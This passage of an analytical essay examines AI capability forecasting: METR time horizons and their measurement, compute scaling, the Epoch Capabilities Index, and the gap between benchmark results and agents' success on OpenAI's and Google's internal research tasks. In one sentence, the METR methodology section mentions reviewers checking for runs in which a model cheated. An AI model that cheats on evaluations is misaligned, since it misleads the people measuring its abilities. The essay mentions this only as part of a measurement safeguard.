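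The derivation requires ε to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This alone is weak evidence, since the growth rates of any two exponentially growing quantities have a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. They therefore also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms are nearly the same. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families, but flattened somewhat at the top. Most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The comparison also does not test the second equation, the one for algorithms.

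That equation leaves out researchers, so it rules out runaway progress in which AI systems improve algorithms without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers as an input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

To model the slowdown, they used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. When they allowed for the flattening within the model families, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

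Progress has since sped up. In November 2026, the horizon was reported to be doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. If the relation above still held, compute would also have to be growing at least tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. After allowing for better chips, that is roughly sixfold and 4.5-fold growth in computing power. Something besides the amount of compute has sped up the horizon's growth, perhaps reasoning training or AI's own contribution to research. A compute slowdown could still slow progress from this faster rate, but the dates in the 2025 forecast are probably too late.

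### Calendar time or compute?

METR plots the time horizon against the date. Forecasters who expect compute growth to slow often prefer to plot it against effective compute. As long as compute grows at a steady rate and the elasticity is constant, the choice makes no difference, because the horizon then grows exponentially in time as well. The two charts give different forecasts only when compute growth changes, and it changed little in the data from 2019 to 2025.

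Defenders of calendar time point to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies' revenue and investment grew much less regularly than the transistor count. In a rough comparison of data up to 2010, the calendar year predicted the count slightly better than cumulative investment did, and cumulative investment predicted it better than annual revenue plus investment. A forecaster in 1990 who adjusted Moore's law for expected investment might therefore have done worse than one who simply extended the trend line.

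An obvious objection to extrapolating a straight line is that if a collapse in investment would break the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. Defenders of the straight line answer that many factors speed up or slow down a trend, such as better design tools or harder physics, and that these tend to cancel out unless one of them is very large. Cumulative investment would probably have given better forecasts than the straight line after 2010, when Moore's law faltered, though investment may have slowed because the law was faltering.

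Chips may also be the wrong comparison. Chip makers learn by producing chips, and costs often fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles (Wright's law). Compute is a direct input to training a model, so there is better reason to expect a cut in compute to affect the trained model.

Effective compute is difficult to use as an axis because only physical compute can be counted directly, while researchers usually infer the algorithmic multiplier from how well models perform. Whitfill and colleagues did this by rearranging their first equation, and estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. With a 3.6-month doubling time for the horizon and fivefold annual compute growth, the same equation gives more than thirtyfold a year. Algorithmic progress may really have accelerated, or ε may be higher for reasoning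 models than for the older models used to estimate it. If forecasters attribute every surprise to algorithms, the horizon will always fit effective compute, and the fit will be of little use for forecasting the next year.

For a forecast of a year or two, when the data centres are already under construction, extrapolating the trend by date is simpler and hard to improve on. Over a decade, a forecast based on compute, unlike one based on date alone, can account for a shortage of chips or money if the forecaster gets the growth rates of compute right.

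## Extrapolating benchmark scores and task length

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what a trained model can do, so they are more closely related to useful work than training compute is. But their units are less consistent, since a gain of one percentage point on a test can reflect a large improvement or almost none.

### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark stops measuring progress when models near the maximum score. Epoch AI points out that it also can't measure progress at the bottom, where bad and terrible models both score 0 percent. A benchmark can be used to compare models only while they score between these extremes, and models improve so quickly that this period is short.

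A benchmark's floor and ceiling can differ from 0 and 100 percent. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options scores about 25 percent, and a model that answers every question correctly still loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong.

Even in the middle of the range, the ratio of two scores depends on which problems the benchmark includes. Suppose model A solves 30 of 100 problems, and model B solves the same 30 and 30 others, so B's score is twice A's. If the designers add 100 easy problems that both models can solve, the scores become 65 and 80 percent. If they instead remove the 30 problems that both models solved, the scores become 0 and 43 percent. The models are the same in all three cases, so a doubled score doesn't mean that B is twice as capable.

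### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI tries to get around floors and ceilings by joining many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests take over when models outgrow the easier ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α is large if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them over a small range of capability.

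Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models scored on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models scored on both. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of everyday reasoning, and fixed the size of the unit by giving that test a slope of 1. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the same method with a different zero and unit.

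Here are four of their capability estimates, with the scores that the equation predicts on three imaginary benchmarks, each with a slope of 4:

| Model | C | Easy test (D = 0.5) | Medium test (D = 2) | Hard test (D = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 98.8% | 17% | 0.05% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 99.4% | 28% | 0.1% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 99.9% | 75% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.98% | 93% | 3.2% |

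For GPT-4o on the medium test, α(C − D) is 4 × (1.77 − 2), or −0.92, so its score is σ(−0.92), or 0.28. o1 scores 2.6 times as high as GPT-4o on that test and more than seven times as high on the hard test, but the two score almost the same on the easy test. If the hard test had 100 questions, o1 would have almost an even chance of getting none right. A forecaster who saw both models score zero could not tell that o1 was much closer to the steep part of the curve.

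The equation can also be used to estimate how long a benchmark stays informative. Going from a score of 10 percent to 90 percent takes 4.4/α units of capability, which is 1.1 units when the slope α is 4. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so a test with a slope of 4 would be informative for about two years and a test with a slope of 8 for about one year.

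A gain of 0.55 is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend is close to a straight line, although the fit uses neither dates nor training compute. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain and probably overestimated, since few models have yet done well on them.

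### The projection for 2028

Capability units mean nothing to most people, so Ho and colleagues also translated them into METR's time horizons. With the horizon h in minutes, their formula is

h = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

It accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Among individual benchmarks with enough data to check, the median was 62 percent.

If capability keeps rising in a straight line, the projected time horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of the interval agree with the formula only if a week has 168 hours, but METR counts hours of human work. In 40-hour working weeks, the projection is about 71 weeks, with an interval of 11 to about 125. That central figure is higher than the formula's result for growth of 0.55 units a year, which is about 1,330 hours, or 33 working weeks.

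If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually and doubles every 4.1 months. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, it would reach about 31 hours by METR's November 2026 update, which reported around 40. Extrapolating capability in a straight line has therefore worked well so far, though the forecast was slightly too slow. However, this method forecasts performance on METR's kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores far exceed what AI manages on research work inside OpenAI and Google.

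### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, there are typically about four attempts per task, and for 29 percent of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

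METR's task times are biased in both directions. The contractors earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for the fastest time, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this pushes the estimates towards the shortest time a person could need. But the contractors have never seen the project before, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who does such work every day, and suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire.

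The AI then attempts each task about six times, with tools and a limit on how much it may write. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. To the results METR fits the logistic curve from the discussion of S-curves above, p = 1/(1 + (τ/h)^β), giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. The 50 percent horizon is h. To find the 80 percent horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for the task length τ, which gives

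τ = h·4^(−1/β)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found 80 percent horizons about a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to a β of 0.86. At that ratio, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes implies an 80 percent horizon of about 27 minutes.

The same curve puts GPT-5's 99 percent horizon at 40 seconds, but METR doesn't publish such figures. To measure them, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

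A 50 percent success rate at a given task length mostly reflects a mix of tasks the model reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails, rather than an even chance on each task. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the 50 percent figure suggests. A model with a two-hour horizon can do roughly half of the two-hour tasks in the suite, and something other than length determines which ones.

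The horizon also doesn't measure the time the AI spends working, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to get the trend. It doesn't use the dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding from the data. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

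| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, all models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025, progress during 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| August 2025, progress during 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026, all models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| November 2026, recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The August figures come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. Progress had sped up, but by much less than those arguments implied.

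In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, many of them long, removed 15 and revised 53. The January row shows the doubling time reported by METR (2026), which was again seven months, or more exactly 196 days. But METR had not retested the oldest models, so this trend combines old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new measurements of all later models. A single line averages slow early growth with faster recent growth, and METR noted that it fitted the data slightly less well than before. The data from 2024 onwards suggested growth of about tenfold a year.

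Faisal reported the 3.6-month figure after the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but the original estimate was seven months, and four months is close to the recent rate.

The forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. A horizon of 40 hours must double 5.6 times to reach 2,000 hours, the length of a person's working year. That would take 20 months at the recent rate and more than three years at the old one.

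It is less clear how widely the faster rate applies. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, and those three focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models hardest. The fourth had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration there would have been hard to detect.

### Checks on the measurement

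The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and other curves give different horizons. METR (2026) reported in March that its curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. Reasonable alternatives cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. In an example from the EA Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, giving Claude Opus 4.6 credit for every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about a quarter.

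*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted a different curve from METR's to results on a set of mathematical programming problems. It assumes that the chance of success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if a model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of similar size, but they differ at high reliability. With exponential decay, the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of it. METR's curve, with a β of 0.86, gives a fifth and 1/208. Anyone forecasting when AI will do a task almost without fail should therefore be wary of starting from the 50 percent trend.

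In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They reanalysed 26 AIs on the 228 tasks and replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a flexible curve that the data can bend:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·f(log₂ τ)

In this formula, a is the AI's ability, and the function f converts human time into difficulty. All the AIs share the same f and slope b. If f is a straight line, the formula is METR's curve with a common slope. The fitted f is close to straight except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

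To test the new curve, they repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both versions of their model beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these AIs had corrected horizons outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The flat stretch makes the history of 2023 and 2024 harder to interpret, but leading models passed 15 minutes long ago, so it casts little doubt on the growth since then.

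A good overall fit can hide a flat stretch like this. *BRIDGE* (2026) also compared estimated difficulty with human time on METR's tasks. It found that a straight line accounted for 81 percent of the variation, with human time increasing by a factor of about 2.26 for each unit of difficulty. This strong relation supports METR's approach as a rough guide, but it doesn't establish that the line is straight everywhere, least of all beyond 30 hours, where the suite had no tasks at the time.

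ErnestScribbler's robustness check, published on 29 November, examines the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Including their uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14 percent. METR also leaves out the people who failed. Counting them raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, presumably because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful professionals' times indicate.

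The doubling time barely changed in this check because it depends only on the slope of the trend line. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. The slope changes only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length.

ErnestScribbler names one error of that kind that he could not test. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, who would have finished them faster than an average professional. The longest tasks would then take an average professional even longer than the data suggest. If this error grew steadily from nothing at one minute to a factor of two at 16 hours, the range would contain about eleven doublings instead of ten, and the doubling time over the whole period would be about 9 percent shorter. Even a fairly large bias of this kind is therefore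 too small to explain the difference between 3.6 and seven months, and correcting for it would shorten the doubling time further.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecast in January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

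Five weeks after Cotra made her forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Her median was only one doubling above that, with ten months left in the forecast period. In March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour figure was weak evidence by itself, because its interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely better than Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, nearly three times Cotra's median for December. Cotra didn't take the figure literally, but she gave weight to the individual results. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also completed a few very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

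Cotra was right that 24 hours was too low, but she seems to have corrected too far after one surprising result. If the horizon was about 40 hours in November, it was at the 80th percentile of her January forecast and less than half of her March guess. METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough, and the year isn't over. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in late November would grow to only about 52 by the end of the year.

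She also gave a reason to doubt that very long horizons will mean the same thing as short ones. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long project splits into parts fairly well, and a project that takes years nearly always does. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. The measured horizon would then understate what AI can do. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers proposed measuring difficulty by how long a *team* of people would need, so work that splits easily would count as less difficult.

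### Does any measure have equal intervals?

Every forecast so far in this section extends a line on some scale. The essay on the missing y-axis argues that no such extension is yet justified for any scale of AI capability. On a thermometer, the step from 20 to 30 degrees is as large as the step from 30 to 40. A scale with this property is called an *interval scale*. Without one, it makes no sense to say that progress is steady, accelerating or slowing down, because each of these statements compares the sizes of steps.

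The formulas of Ho and colleagues show how much a forecast depends on the scale. Suppose capability starts at GPT-5's level and rises by 0.55 units a year. The last column gives the score on the imaginary hard test described above.

| Years after GPT-5 | Capability | Time horizon | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3% |
| 1 | 3.20 | 23 hours | 23% |
| 2 | 3.75 | 175 hours | 73% |
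| 3 | 4.30 | 1,330 hours | 96% |

All three columns describe the same models, but capability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows faster and faster, and the score rises at an increasing rate before levelling off.

The essay's author does not consider the capability column the true one, even though it came from a careful statistical fit. The logistic function determines how large a gain each score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit, and going from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. Other functions would fit the scores about as well and give different units, though the author admits that this alone would change the broad picture only a little.

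The author is more worried that people design benchmarks to suit the models of the day. Most new benchmarks since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Some of the acceleration in the ECI could come from this change.

Time horizons contain much the same information as test scores, even though they look safer to extrapolate because an hour is a real unit and a horizon of zero would really mean zero. A model's horizon roughly doubles for every six percentage points it gains on METR's suite as a whole, so a steep curve of horizons corresponds to a nearly straight line of scores. One explanation is that the time a person needs generally multiplies with each step in difficulty. An adult can recall a product from the times tables in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks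 to answer a doctoral exam question in mathematics that a good student answers in an hour. Few people would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human times do multiply in this way, an AI that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon.

Treating the horizon as a measure of capability also leads to strange results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. By that measure, the 426-minute gain between two versions of one product was a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. This result comes from using minutes as units of capability, not from a flaw in METR's data, since any quantity that more than doubles will produce a similar comparison.

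### The replies

One reply is that hours are the right unit for economic purposes, since employers pay for labour by the hour, and a model that can take on jobs twice as long may be about twice as useful. The essay's author grants that this isn't a crazy idea but thinks horizons and measured productivity are too loosely linked to support it.

Nguyen and Fithian's work provides the basis for a statistical reply, because their model gives ability a definite unit. One more unit multiplies an AI's odds of success by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. When they plotted these abilities and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's published chart, and closer to it than their own corrected time horizons were. METR's chart, with its logarithmic axis, may therefore be a better picture of ability than of task length. The essay's author answers that such a scale measures how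 likely a model is to succeed on test tasks, and that nobody knows how that relates to being good at software engineering.

The dispute matters most in practice for the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI treats a change of slope in the ECI as a change in the speed of progress, and found a similar change in METR's horizons at about the same time. The author suspects that both results have the same flaw. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single actions that take seconds or minutes, and most of the others are longer jobs. Models moved from the short tasks to the longer jobs at about the time the trend steepened. Longer jobs separate models more sharply because small gains in each step compound. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of 20-step jobs, and one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 67 percent.

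This suspicion has to be about a flaw in the tests, because an ordinary change of scale could not produce the effect. Redrawing a trend on another smoothly changing scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same number, so if progress suddenly became twice as fast on one such scale, it did so on all of them. A scale can create a false break or hide a real one only if it has a kink at the same point, for example where two sets of tasks are joined.

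The join probably explains only a small part of the acceleration. In its original paper, METR compared growth from 2023 to 2025, measured without the shortest tasks, with growth on the whole suite since 2019, and the two rates agreed to within 11 percent. By contrast, the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 means that the growth rate nearly doubled. Leading models had also passed the join by 2025, and growth appears to have sped up again since then. But METR has changed its tasks twice in that time, and each change could have added a join. Retesting several generations of models on one unchanged set of long tasks would help settle how much of the acceleration the joins explain.

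A commenter on the essay replied that people have found ways to measure and predict complicated things before. The history of the thermometer, which the essay also discusses, partly supports this. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, so the size of a degree varied between early thermometers. Physicists needed a long time and a theory of heat to settle on a common scale, and AI research has no such theory yet.

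Forecasters don't need to choose a scale for capability if they predict something that doesn't depend on it. For example, they can check whether some model has completed half of a given set of 500-hour software tasks by the end of 2027, but not whether AI has become ten times as capable by then.

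## From benchmark tasks to real work

An AI could complete half of a given set of 500-hour software tasks without ever finishing a 500-hour job that an employer wanted done. Anyone who uses time horizons to forecast jobs or the pace of research therefore also needs to know how success on test tasks relates to success on ordinary work. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published internal data on this relationship. AI does much worse on their employees' tasks than its test results suggest, but it is less clear whether it is also improving more slowly on those tasks.

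### Why success on a test may not carry over

Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can score so that they can mark thousands of attempts cheaply. Naam, an author and investor, points out that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, even within computer science. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 solved 77 percent of a set of olympiad-style science problems but only 25 percent of the open-ended research tasks released with them. Some of that gap may exist simply because the research tasks were harder.

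Real tasks also depend on unwritten context. METR's instructions have to be complete enough for a contractor who has never seen the project, while a colleague can leave out most of the information needed to do the task well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a study finding that many code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, would not be merged into the real project. The tests check that the code works, but maintainers also have to read the code and build on it for years.

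Reliability matters because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a task would take a person a time T, and that instructing the agent and checking its result takes a fraction c of that. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the person redoes the task after every failure, the expected time is

cT + (1 − p)T

so delegating saves time only if p is greater than c. With c at 0.3, an agent that succeeds 23 percent of the time makes the work 7 percent slower. At 46 percent it saves 16 percent of the time, and at 80 percent it saves half. This assumes that the person notices every failure, which is easier when a program crashes than when an argument is subtly wrong.

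The last reason is that companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and is easiest to apply where a computer can recognise them. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. AI may therefore improve fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

There is less evidence than commonly assumed that AI does better on tasks whose results are easy to check. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks for properties that might explain which ones AI succeeds at, and found that no simple, measurable property explained it well. But METR can score all of those tasks automatically, so the comparison left out work that can't be scored that way, where the difference should be largest.

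### METR's developer trials

The most direct way to measure AI's effect on real work is to have people do their own jobs with and without it. In early 2025, METR tried this with sixteen experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, a result also reported in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys that rely on self-reported speedups.

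The best models at the time had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tests, meaning they could complete half of the hour-long tasks, yet they could still slow down a professional who knew the code. The 19 percent slowdown is now out of date, since newer data from METR suggests that later models speed developers up. The size of the speedup is unclear because the follow-up trial had problems.

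Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the speed-up in the raw data.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose three tasks would take two hours each without AI. With AI, a developer starts all three together and finishes them after three hours. Each task has taken three hours from start to finish, so the trial records a 50 percent slowdown, although the developer has done six hours' work in three.

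METR has since piloted a different design, described in the 30 November 2026 entry of *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes. Every participant has eight hours of active working time for the same task, which is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigns each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants can't withhold tasks, and none of them has to work without AI. However, the trial measures only how much better one model is than the other, and only on a task whose answer is easy to check.

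### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

Companies can also study the work their employees hand to agents. OpenAI published two reports on this in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. The September report explains the method, in which an AI agent acting as a classifier examines the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents, estimates how long each would have taken a person, and judges whether the coding agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

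OpenAI updated the method for November. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affects agents' success more than its length does. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second kind as core software engineering, supposedly what these agents do best.

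Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the averages too high as a measure of research work in general, since the tasks hardest to judge are likely to be the open-ended ones. Counting only unassisted successes biases them downward, because a researcher who sees an agent going wrong may correct it after five minutes to save time, even if it would eventually have recovered. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

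The researchers find the agents useful at these success rates. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. OpenAI sells these agents and its researchers don't pay list prices, so neither number is a market valuation. But an agent that fails on more than half of its longer tasks can still be worth having if its failures are easy to spot.

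### When people change what they delegate

Agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but OpenAI warns that the tasks also changed, as researchers learned what agents do well and gave them more of it. If half of a team's tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the October agents would succeed on 52 percent. If the team shifted to three-quarters monitoring, the same agents would succeed on 65.5 percent.

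Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. At the start of the year, agents there mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, and by August they were doing notably more run monitoring and technical help. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task fall into the same band.

People also give agents more ambitious work as they come to trust them. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level work over time. Outside the company, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, looked at individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that the share who had submitted a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. If researchers give agents harder tasks within each band, the success rate will rise more slowly than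 the agents' ability and could even fall.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger. The company could find out by giving October's agents the tasks its researchers delegated in March, starting from the code as it was then. This would keep the tasks constant, as a benchmark does, while using work that researchers had needed done.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, instead adds messier tasks to the tests. In one, mentioned earlier, models design evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

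Models show signs of progress on the first task. According to Newsroom America, METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year ago every model was "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can reach METR's bar and still not be worth running. The two grades show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time because nobody knows how far apart they are. METR also has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

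OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints in interviews that The Rundown AI describes, criticising the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

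### Naam's comparison

Naam quantifies the gap for each company by dividing a time horizon estimated from benchmarks by the horizon he finds in the company's internal data, both at 80 percent success.

| Benchmark-based estimate | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| From the ECI score of the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
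| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, progress keeps speeding up until AI far exceeds human abilities.

The internal horizon is the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. Faisal gives Naam's figures as about nine minutes for Google, based on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. A rough calculation gives the same OpenAI figure. If each band in OpenAI's data is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 hours for one and 5.7 for the other), METR's curve passes through both October success rates when β is 0.66 and the 50 percent horizon is 2 hours and 13 minutes. The curve's 80 percent horizon is then 16 minutes.

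But this extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks were 48 percent instead of 46, the 80 percent horizon would be 26 minutes, and at 44 percent it would be 9 minutes. Success rates on shorter tasks would give a much more precise estimate of that horizon.

The benchmark side converts a model's ECI score into a time horizon, using the observed relation between the two. Multiplying the internal horizons by the ratios in the first row gives about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 for Google's. Naam gets 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. Dividing that by the ratio of 133 gives 12 minutes, so this row uses a lower figure for OpenAI than the adjusted 16 minutes, which would give a ratio of 100.

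One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong measure, and this objection has merit. METR's own November measurement put the best 50 percent horizon at around 40 hours. In METR's original data, 80 percent horizons were about a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons, which would make the best 80 percent horizon about 8 hours instead of 26.7. The ratios of 133 and 177 would then fall to about 40 and 53. METR's measurements are also rough. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on a later result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Still, no plausible correction of this kind would eliminate a fortyfold gap. Naam's comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't use the ECI, though it tests a forecast rather than a measurement.

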